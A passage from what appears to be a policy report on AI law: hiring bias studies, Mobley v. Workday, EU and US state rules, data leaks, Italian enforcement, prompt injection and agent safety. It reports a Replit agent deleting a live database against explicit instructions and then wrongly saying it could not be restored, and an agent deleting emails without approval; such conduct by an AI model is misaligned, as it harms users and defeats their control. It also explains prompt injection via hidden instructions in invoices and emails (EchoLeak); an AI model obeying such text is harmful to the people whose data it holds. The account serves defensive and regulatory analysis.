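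Finally, people need a way to get errors corrected, even if they don't use the tool. When the Munich publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February, Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Google asked for more information two weeks later. A correction duty could set a deadline for human review and require the provider to then test whether differently worded questions still produce the false claim.

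## What rules apply when a workplace tool shapes decisions about people?

A recruiter has a hundred applications for one job. She pastes them and the job advert into a general office AI assistant, which her company bought for drafting email and summarising meetings, and asks it to rank the applicants. She reads the top twenty applications and rejects the other eighty. The ranking may favour one group even though nobody at the company, the vendor or the model's developer meant to disadvantage anyone, and the recruiter could hardly tell from a single list.

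Bias can come from the model's training text, in which engineers are more often men and nurses more often women. It can also come from the recruiter's instructions, since a model asked to find people who resemble the firm's best performers may favour whatever those performers share, including their age or sex. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models and found that assertive wording in a job advert lowered the scores they gave to women, while wording about cooperation partly reversed this. But the experiment explicitly labelled the candidates' demographic group, and those labels were the main cause of the gaps, so the effect may be weaker when a model is given only a name.

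Job applications are a third source of bias. A model that marks down career gaps will mark down people who stopped working because they were ill or raising children, even if their applications don't mention the reason. Lawyers call a feature that stands in for a protected trait a proxy.

### What the experiments found

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model two applications that differ only in details suggesting race or sex. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models whether to invite entry-level job applicants to a phone interview. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries, suggest jobs and write recommendations. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) used real American mortgage applications, and Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) used emergency medical cases.

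| Study | Models and cases | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each | Names typical of Black or White Americans | The 2023 model favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, sex | 13 models, 48,048 pairs each | Male or female first names | The 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured women by up to 5.8 |
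| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words | Average salary estimates 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for men |
| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgage applications | Race and credit score | Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval |
| Omar and colleagues | 9 models, 1,000 cases | Race, income, housing and sexuality | More advanced scans for richer patients; far more mental health referrals for some gay and transgender patients |

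The two hiring studies seem to conflict, since most newer models favoured women for interviews but the models in the salary study suggested higher salaries for men. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, because Keita and colleagues included older ones such as GPT-3.5, which favoured men in both studies. The tasks also differ, so a model could recommend interviewing a woman and then suggest paying her less.

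Keita and colleagues also gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In their separate test on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap where they had a detectable effect, and the descriptive words explained the rest. Deleting names from applications would therefore remove only part of such a gap.

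Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. Bowen and colleagues largely removed the gap in mortgage approvals by telling the model to use no bias. Keita and colleagues review a 2025 hiring experiment in which similar simple instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

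Most applicants would see no difference, since GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applicants in only 5.8 percent of the race pairs. Its gap of 2.1 points was about the same as the gap among real employers in an American field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, so it is hard to say that the tool was worse than the people it might replace. But if many employers use the same model, an applicant would face the same bias at each of them. Because the direction of the bias varies so much between models, tasks and instructions, an employer cannot tell from published studies which group its own tool favours. The employer has to test the tool as its recruiters use it, and test again when the vendor changes the model.

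### Counting who gets through

The simplest test compares selection rates, the share of each group that passes a stage. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants are men and 40 are women, and the top 20 includes 15 men and 5 women.

- Men's selection rate: 15 ÷ 60 = 25 percent
- Women's selection rate: 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5 percent
- Ratio: 12.5 ÷ 25 = 0.5

Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The recruiter's list clearly fails this test. A list of thirteen men and seven women would have narrowly passed, with a ratio of 0.81.

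But a ratio from so few people is weak evidence. If the tool had picked twenty names at random, it would have chosen five women or fewer about one time in ten. The same percentages among a thousand applicants would almost never arise by chance. The rule can also miss real bias. A gap of 2.1 percentage points gives a passing ratio of 0.96 if the tool advances half of the favoured group, but only 0.58 if it advances 5 percent. An employer therefore needs a statistical test as well as the ratio.

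Failing the test does not by itself break the law. American courts call a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group "disparate impact", and the University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out how a case proceeds. The applicant must first identify a practice with a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less effect on the group. With a language model, the alternative may be as simple as a different instruction, which could make a refusal hard to defend.

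### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on such tools tests whether the vendor is liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its system and got none. The case concerns screening algorithms in general, so its rulings would matter for language models too.

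In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let most of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* go ahead. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruits candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. An agent counts as an employer under federal discrimination law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024). In her order, Lin found no adequate allegation that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, so the case depends on their effects.

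In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. Workday has since argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion. Lin rejected Workday's argument, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claim could still fail on a later appeal.

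HR Dive reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff who has had asthma and cancer because she now alleged that the software screened people by medical leave and by patterns of treatment and recovery, which can serve as proxies for disability. In the same order, Lin let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). A vendor based in California may therefore have to defend claims under that state's law over rejections elsewhere.

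The applicants have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. A vendor that tests its tool through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep the results from the people the tool rejected. Workday denies the accusations, as ITPro reports in *'The claims in the suit are false'*. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

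Private suits have become more important because the federal government has largely withdrawn. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop relying on disparate impact, but the order does not bind private plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case and later deleted the guidance it had cited.

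State laws differ on whether discrimination by AI must be intentional to be illegal. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans only AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The recruiter's biased ranking could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply the disparate impact standard to automated hiring tools, and New York City requires bias audits of some such tools.

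### What the EU will require in advance

Discrimination law mostly applies after somebody has lost a job. The EU also forbids indirect discrimination, but from December 2027 the AI Act will add duties that apply before and during a tool's use. The Act classifies tools that filter applications, evaluate candidates or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal as high-risk. It exempts some tools that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but never tools that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal data almost certainly counts as profiling.

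| Provider's duty | What it means for a tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, including those from likely misuse; reduce them; test against measures chosen beforehand; repeat throughout the tool's life |
| Data quality | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias |
| Logs | Record events automatically, so that people can trace how the tool worked |
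| Human oversight | Let the recruiter understand the tool's limits, disregard or override its ranking, and stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level, state it in the instructions, and withstand errors and attacks |

Before selling the tool, the provider must also write technical documentation and assess whether the tool complies. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves. The Act sets no numerical limit on bias or error, so its effect will depend largely on technical standards that are still missing. But a market surveillance authority will be able to demand the provider's documentation, whereas the applicants in Mobley could not get Workday's test data.

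The employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool and monitor how it performs. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider. It must inform workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk tool, and tell applicants when it uses one to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

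Some deployers must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the tool and how people can complain. A city council that screens job applicants would have to do one, as would a bank that scores borrowers, but a private shoe shop hiring sales staff would not.

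Bias testing conflicts with data protection law, because an employer can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the July amendments widened an exception for this purpose. Deployers, as well as providers, may now process sensitive data to detect or correct certain biases, if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The exception permits testing but does not require it. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so an employer could run the calculation above under ordinary data protection rules.

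### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer that uses an assistant sold for ranking job applicants is a deployer. If the vendor offers the assistant only for drafting and summarising, an employer that uses it to rank applicants takes on the provider's duties, as the shoe shop did when it used its chat to judge credit. A company also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

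Like the shop, such an employer may get no help from the vendor. It is unclear whether a company becomes a provider if one recruiter briefly uses the assistant this way without permission. A company that forbids such use, trains its staff and blocks obvious requests would have a better argument that it never gave the assistant a new purpose. Most employers would do better to buy a product sold for hiring, or not to use the assistant for ranking at all.

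### California's test of human involvement

Regulations in force since October 2025 apply California's employment discrimination law to automated tools. Employers must keep the tools' data for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. A second set of rules, under the state's privacy law, will bind businesses from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares these rules with Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day.

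The California privacy rules apply only to larger businesses, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to tools that "substantially replace" human decisions. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter had read all hundred applications and met these conditions, the rules would not apply. She read only twenty, so the company would struggle to show that a human was involved in rejecting the other eighty.

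A business covered by the rules must notify people before using the tool, explain on request how the tool reached its output, and let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers that want to use this exception would need evidence that their tool does not discriminate, which gives them a reason to test it.

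### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), and a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

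The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires disclosure and a chance to object. It covers tools that "materially influence" decisions on jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company must give notice before it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to correct wrong personal data. The person can also ask for review by a trained human who considers the primary evidence and does not simply default to the tool's output. The company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

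The law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. It also excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so the recruiter could probably ask the assistant to summarise a hundred applications without triggering the law. If she asks it to rank them, she intends to use it for a hiring decision, and the exclusion probably no longer applies. Her employer would normally remain a deployer, unlike in the EU, because the law does not count a company as a developer if it builds or adapts a tool only for internal use.

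Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a company usually gets sixty days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough by its own estimate for 0.4 of a full-time post. Rejected applicants can't sue under the new law, but they can still sue for discrimination. In those suits, the court divides fault between the vendor and the employer. A vendor is not liable for uses it did not intend, document or market. Generally, neither side can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

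### What employers and vendors object to

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve more months and complains that the state has not published a cost estimate. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding. This is a fair complaint, especially for small employers, which Colorado does not exempt. Still, the duties are modest. A notice on a careers page costs little, and employers can refuse reviews that would be commercially unreasonable.

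Employers also object that they can't tell which tools the law covers. Under the October draft of the rules, a tool's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but only the employer has records of how the recruiter decided, so almost no applicant could prove that the tool influenced the decision. The draft lets the employer rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

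The third objection is that deployers cannot see inside a vendor's product. The draft would require them to name the sources of the personal data used, and it presumes that they know their vendors' sources. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with long chains of suppliers, and wants them to have to disclose only categories of sources. The statute partly supports this argument, since it requires these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. Consumer groups have the opposite concern, and EPIC, an American privacy group, told the attorney general in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

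An employer can measure a tool's effects without seeing inside it, because the selection-rate calculation requires only the applicants' groups and results. A small employer that hires twice a year will never have enough applicants for a reliable result, but a vendor with thousands of clients could pool their applicant data if the clients collected and shared it lawfully. Colorado's 2024 law would have given vendors a legal reason to do this, because its duty of reasonable care covered them as well as employers. The 2026 law requires vendors to disclose known limitations, but not to look for new ones.

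## What must be done about leaked data, hostile instructions and agents that act?

The recruiter who pasted a hundred applications into an office assistant also sent the applicants' personal data to another company. That may be lawful if her employer has a suitable contract with the vendor. Many office assistants can also search a company's mail and files, so they handle far more data than staff type into them. Outsiders can hide instructions in an email or document that the assistant will read. If the assistant can send messages or change records, its errors take effect before anyone checks them.

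### Where a user's data can escape

Suppose a manager at the shoe shop asks an AI office assistant to draft a reply to an employee who disputes her sick pay. Search software finds the employee's emails and a doctor's note and adds them to the model's input. The assistant looks up the sick pay rules on the web, writes the draft and stores a note about the dispute for later. The employee's data are now in several places and could leave the company from any of them.

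| Stage | What it holds | How data can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the manager types or attaches | The manager uses a private account or a tool the company hasn't approved |
| Retrieved files | Emails, the doctor's note | The search software opens files the manager has no right to see |
| Logs | The whole conversation | An intruder, the vendor's staff or a court order reaches them |
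| Memory | Notes for later conversations | Details of the illness turn up in an unrelated answer |
| Training | Conversations the provider reuses | A later model repeats rare passages word for word |
| Outside tools | Web searches, calendar entries, messages | A search query carries the employee's name and illness to another company |

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), Natanzi and Tang stress that each vulnerable part of a system needs its own protection. For example, training methods that keep a model from memorising text do not stop search software from opening too many files.

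Many leaks start with what users put in a prompt. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. In March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, according to the agency's register. The spreadsheet held names, addresses, birth dates and some sensitive information about people who had applied to a housing programme. Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025) reports that the agency confirmed the full scale only in October, when it began contacting the 2,031 people affected. The agency could no longer control what happened to the data, although uploading a file to ChatGPT doesn't publish it. It has since issued guidance to staff and installed safeguards to prevent such uploads.

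An approved tool can also read files it should be blocked from. In January 2026, Microsoft found that a coding error had let its Copilot Chat assistant summarise emails labelled confidential. The error affected messages in users' sent and draft folders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) notes that this happened even where companies had set rules to prevent data loss. According to DIGIT, Microsoft replied that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That makes the error much less serious than a leak to strangers. But companies had used the labels to keep these emails out of Copilot, and users had no way to notice that the labels had failed.

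Users can also publish conversations by accident. In 2025, ChatGPT let people share a conversation through a link and tick a box to make it visible to search engines. Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI withdrew the option within days of the complaints, calling it a "short-lived experiment", as Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. OpenAI's security chief said the feature had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. Users had formally agreed by ticking the box, which had a warning next to it. Weeks later, shared conversations with Grok also appeared on Google.

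In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until September and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's business product. A company that wants its conversations to stay private therefore needs to know how long the vendor keeps them, as well as who can read them.

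### What Italy's data protection authority has decided

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has acted against more chatbots than most of its European counterparts.

| Service | What the Garante found | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A leak OpenAI had not reported to it, no identified legal basis for training, poor privacy information, no age checks | Temporary ban (2023); €15 million fine and an order to run an information campaign (2024) |
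| Replika | No identified legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy, no age checks | Block (2023); €5 million fine and an order to comply with the law (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Unclear information on what data it collected and why; storage in China without the required safeguards | Ban on processing Italian users' data (2025) |
| Character.AI | A poor privacy notice, a late impact assessment, weak protection of minors | €158,000 fine (2026) |

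The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the Garante suspended the ban in April and ordered OpenAI to make several changes. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024.

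On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine and the order to run a campaign. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's authority was in charge. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no such base when it released ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

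The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before that date. The court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities and held that a case must move to the new lead authority unless there has already been a final decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was complete, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew who was allowed to investigate it.

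The rule is clear, but it lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening a subsidiary. The court did not say whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations, but PPC Land is less sure, given criticism that the authority is slow. The other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin.

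The Garante fined Luka, the maker of Replika, eleven months before the Rome ruling. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) leaves out this fine when it sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". According to the Garante's announcement, Luka said it excluded minors but had no way of checking users' ages in February 2023, and the checks it added later were still deficient. The Garante also opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trained its model. Luka's appeal was pending in May 2025. The Rome court's reasoning would help Luka only if it too had a recognised base in another EU country before the fine.

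The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot on 28 January 2025, after a complaint from a consumer organisation. Two days later it ordered them to limit their processing of Italian users' data. The companies had answered that they did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to them. D'Ottavio explains in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' data* that the authority rejected this because people in Italy could still reach the chatbot on its website, even though the app had gone from Italian app stores. Such an order is hard to enforce against a company that denies the law applies to it. It also covers only these companies' handling of data. DeepSeek's models are free to download, and an Italian firm that runs one on its own servers sends nothing to China.

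The Character.AI fine, which Borsa Italiana reported in July 2026, is so small that the cost of fixing the faults probably matters more to the company. Across all four cases, the bans changed within days what Italian users could do, while the fines took years and the largest was overturned. After the Rome ruling, authorities can still act quickly in urgent cases, when the GDPR lets any of them take provisional measures even if another country's authority is in charge.

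### Why filters cannot remove prompt injection

A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction for AI assistants to forward the manager's latest emails. An assistant might follow this instruction, which a bookkeeper would find odd and ignore. Researchers call this prompt injection. It differs from the jailbreaks described earlier because the attacker may never use the tool, and the victim may be the person who does.

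The weakness arises because the vendor's instructions, the manager's request and the invoice reach the model as one sequence, and it predicts what comes next from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programmers solved the database problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the software can never treat a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation, so the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

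Developers can train a model to give the vendor's instructions priority, and they can add filters that look for suspicious text. Both help, but an attacker can keep sending new versions of a message until one gets through. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers also get past filters by changing the language, script or formatting of a message while keeping its meaning.

The British agency therefore wants companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, according to The Record. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that the danger is greatest when a tool can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The shop, for example, could stop its assistant from sending anything to outside addresses. But the assistant would be much less useful if it couldn't answer suppliers'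 emails, and vendors mostly sell assistants on the promise that they can do all three.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at the security company Aim named EchoLeak, could have let an outsider obtain internal information by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could have retrieved the email and sent the information to the outsider. The employee would not have had to click on anything, and the leak could have included any file or message Copilot could access for that person.

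Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It said no customer had been affected. Aim made the flaw public in June 2025, about five months after reporting it. A central repair protects every customer at once, an advantage over software that each company has to update. But customers had to rely on Microsoft's word that nobody had used the flaw, because Microsoft held most of the evidence.

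### When the tool acts

A manager can delete a bad draft, but once an agent has sent an email or paid a refund, she can only try to repair the damage. An agent can also make hundreds of such mistakes before she checks its work.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. Although he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would keep test databases separate from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent can only plan.

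In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a free agent program, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to shorten its record of the conversation. It lost her instruction to wait and began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by sending messages from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

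Lemkin and Yue both gave their models sensible instructions as text. A model may misread such an instruction, give it too little weight or, as in Yue's case, no longer receive it. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce the same rule far more reliably. For example, a mail program can block every deletion until the user presses a button, even if the model no longer has the instruction.

### Duties and where they come from

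Few laws mention agents, so companies have to work out most of their duties from rules on data, product security and high-risk AI. The table applies these duties to the shoe shop's support agent, which can look up orders and issue refunds.

| Duty | What the shop or its vendor would do | Main legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | Let the agent open the customer's own order, not the whole customer database | GDPR rules on data minimisation and security |
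| Confirmation | Have staff approve refunds above €100 and every deletion | AI Act, through human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Records of actions | Log each file opened, each refund and each approval | AI Act for high-risk systems; Cyber Resilience Act |
| Stop and undo | Cut off the agent's access with one command; hold refunds for an hour; keep backups | AI Act for stopping high-risk systems; GDPR for restoring lost personal data |
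| Vulnerability reporting | Give researchers a contact address, repair flaws, report those that attackers exploit | Cyber Resilience Act |

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not cover a support agent that only handles returns. For most office and customer service agents in the EU, data protection law will therefore remain the strongest source of these duties. But it protects only personal data, so an agent that deletes a product catalogue or pays the wrong supplier may not breach it.

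Least access gives a company the most protection for its effort because it limits the damage from both errors and attacks. The agent should have its own account with few permissions rather than use the manager's login. If it needs a sensitive file, the company can grant access for that task and withdraw it afterwards.

Requiring people to confirm an agent's actions protects them less than it appears to. An employee who has to approve 200 refunds a day will soon approve them without reading, so a company should reserve approval for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The approval screen should also get the amount and the recipient directly from the payment software, because a hostile instruction could change a summary written by the model as well as the payment itself.

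Records let a company find out afterwards what went wrong. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that companies log which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved them, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. At many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. But a log that copies every conversation in full also stores personal data that can leak. The shop can reduce this risk by recording that the agent opened order 4711 and refunded €50, without keeping the customer's whole message, and by deleting old entries on a schedule.

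### Stopping an agent

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the law must also settle the harder questions of who may press the button, on what evidence, and when the system may restart. Perez surveyed forty sets of rules and guidelines from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none covered all of these questions.

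Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Cases involving agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while cases involving harms such as false information mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution to do it. The true share is probably lower, because incident collections over-represent cases that made the news and may omit systems that somebody stopped in time.

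Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a chatbot because the agent's work may continue in other systems. After the shop closes the chat window, refunds may still be waiting in the payment system, or a second agent may carry on with a task the first one gave it. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for instance if it has deleted old customer records but not yet saved the new ones. The person who notices the problem may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face did not know when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A company therefore needs to be able to stop an agent at several points, and the most dependable is usually the account the agent uses to reach other software.

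Customers also need a plan for when someone else cuts off their access to a model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and finished restoring access on 1 July. A shop whose support agent depended on one of those models would have needed another model or enough staff to answer shoppers.

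### Reporting flaws, in Europe and America

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also design products that limit unauthorised access and record relevant activity, give people a way to report flaws, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

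The Act fits office assistants imperfectly. It covers an app that a company installs, along with the remote processing the app needs to work, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. The early warning applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so by Microsoft's account EchoLeak would not have triggered it. The Act will also require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but if the British agency is right, prompt injection is such a vulnerability in every assistant that reads outsiders' text. Authorities could hardly ban all these assistants, so they are more likely to ask whether the manufacturer assessed the risk and limited what an attacker could achieve, since the Act ties its requirements to such an assessment.

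The United States has no comparable federal law. Perez notes that state AI statutes require companies to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to halt a running system. In July 2026, members of Congress proposed a law they called the AI Kill Switch Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, advises organisations in a voluntary framework to have a way of deactivating AI systems that do not perform as intended. In early 2026 it began work on standards for agents, including how an agent should identify itself to other software and prove what its user has allowed it to do. Companies do not have to follow NIST's standards, but customers can write them into contracts, and a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

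### Who pays when an agent errs

The company that uses an agent usually pays first for the agent's mistakes. If a shop's agent refunds €500 instead of €50, the shop must try to recover the extra €450 from the customer. It could also seek compensation from the vendor, but vendors' standard contracts commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. A small shop has little chance of negotiating better terms.

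Agents can also commit a company to a deal. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software, such as ordering ten pairs of shoes instead of one, can sometimes cancel, but only if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake. The company has no such right when its own agent errs and must rely on the general law of mistake, which may help if the customer must have known that a price was wrong.

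People whose data leaks can claim compensation under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can be enough for a claim, and that the company responsible for the data must prove its security was appropriate. A company would struggle to prove this if it had given its assistant access to every personnel file without a reason. If the vendor was also at fault, the company can recover part of the compensation from the vendor.

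The EU's updated product liability rules will also cover destroyed or corrupted data, but only data not used professionally. Someone whose agent wiped a private inbox could therefore claim compensation from the manufacturer, while a business that lost its customer database, as Lemkin briefly did, would have to rely on its contract and its backups.

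## How are unintended consequences looked for before release?

Companies also look for harms before launch, since compensation comes only after someone has been hurt. Their usual methods work well for problems they already have in mind but are much weaker at finding unexpected ones. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests, then began withdrawing it four days later.

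### From a list of uses to a gradual launch

Suppose a pharmacy chain plans a chatbot to answer customers' questions about symptoms and medicines. A careful company would take six steps, roughly in this order, and repeat some of them after each change.

| Step | Input | Output | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping uses and affected groups | Product plans, interviews, past complaints | A list of uses, misuses and people at risk | Predictable problems, such as parents asking about doses for children | Uses nobody thought of |
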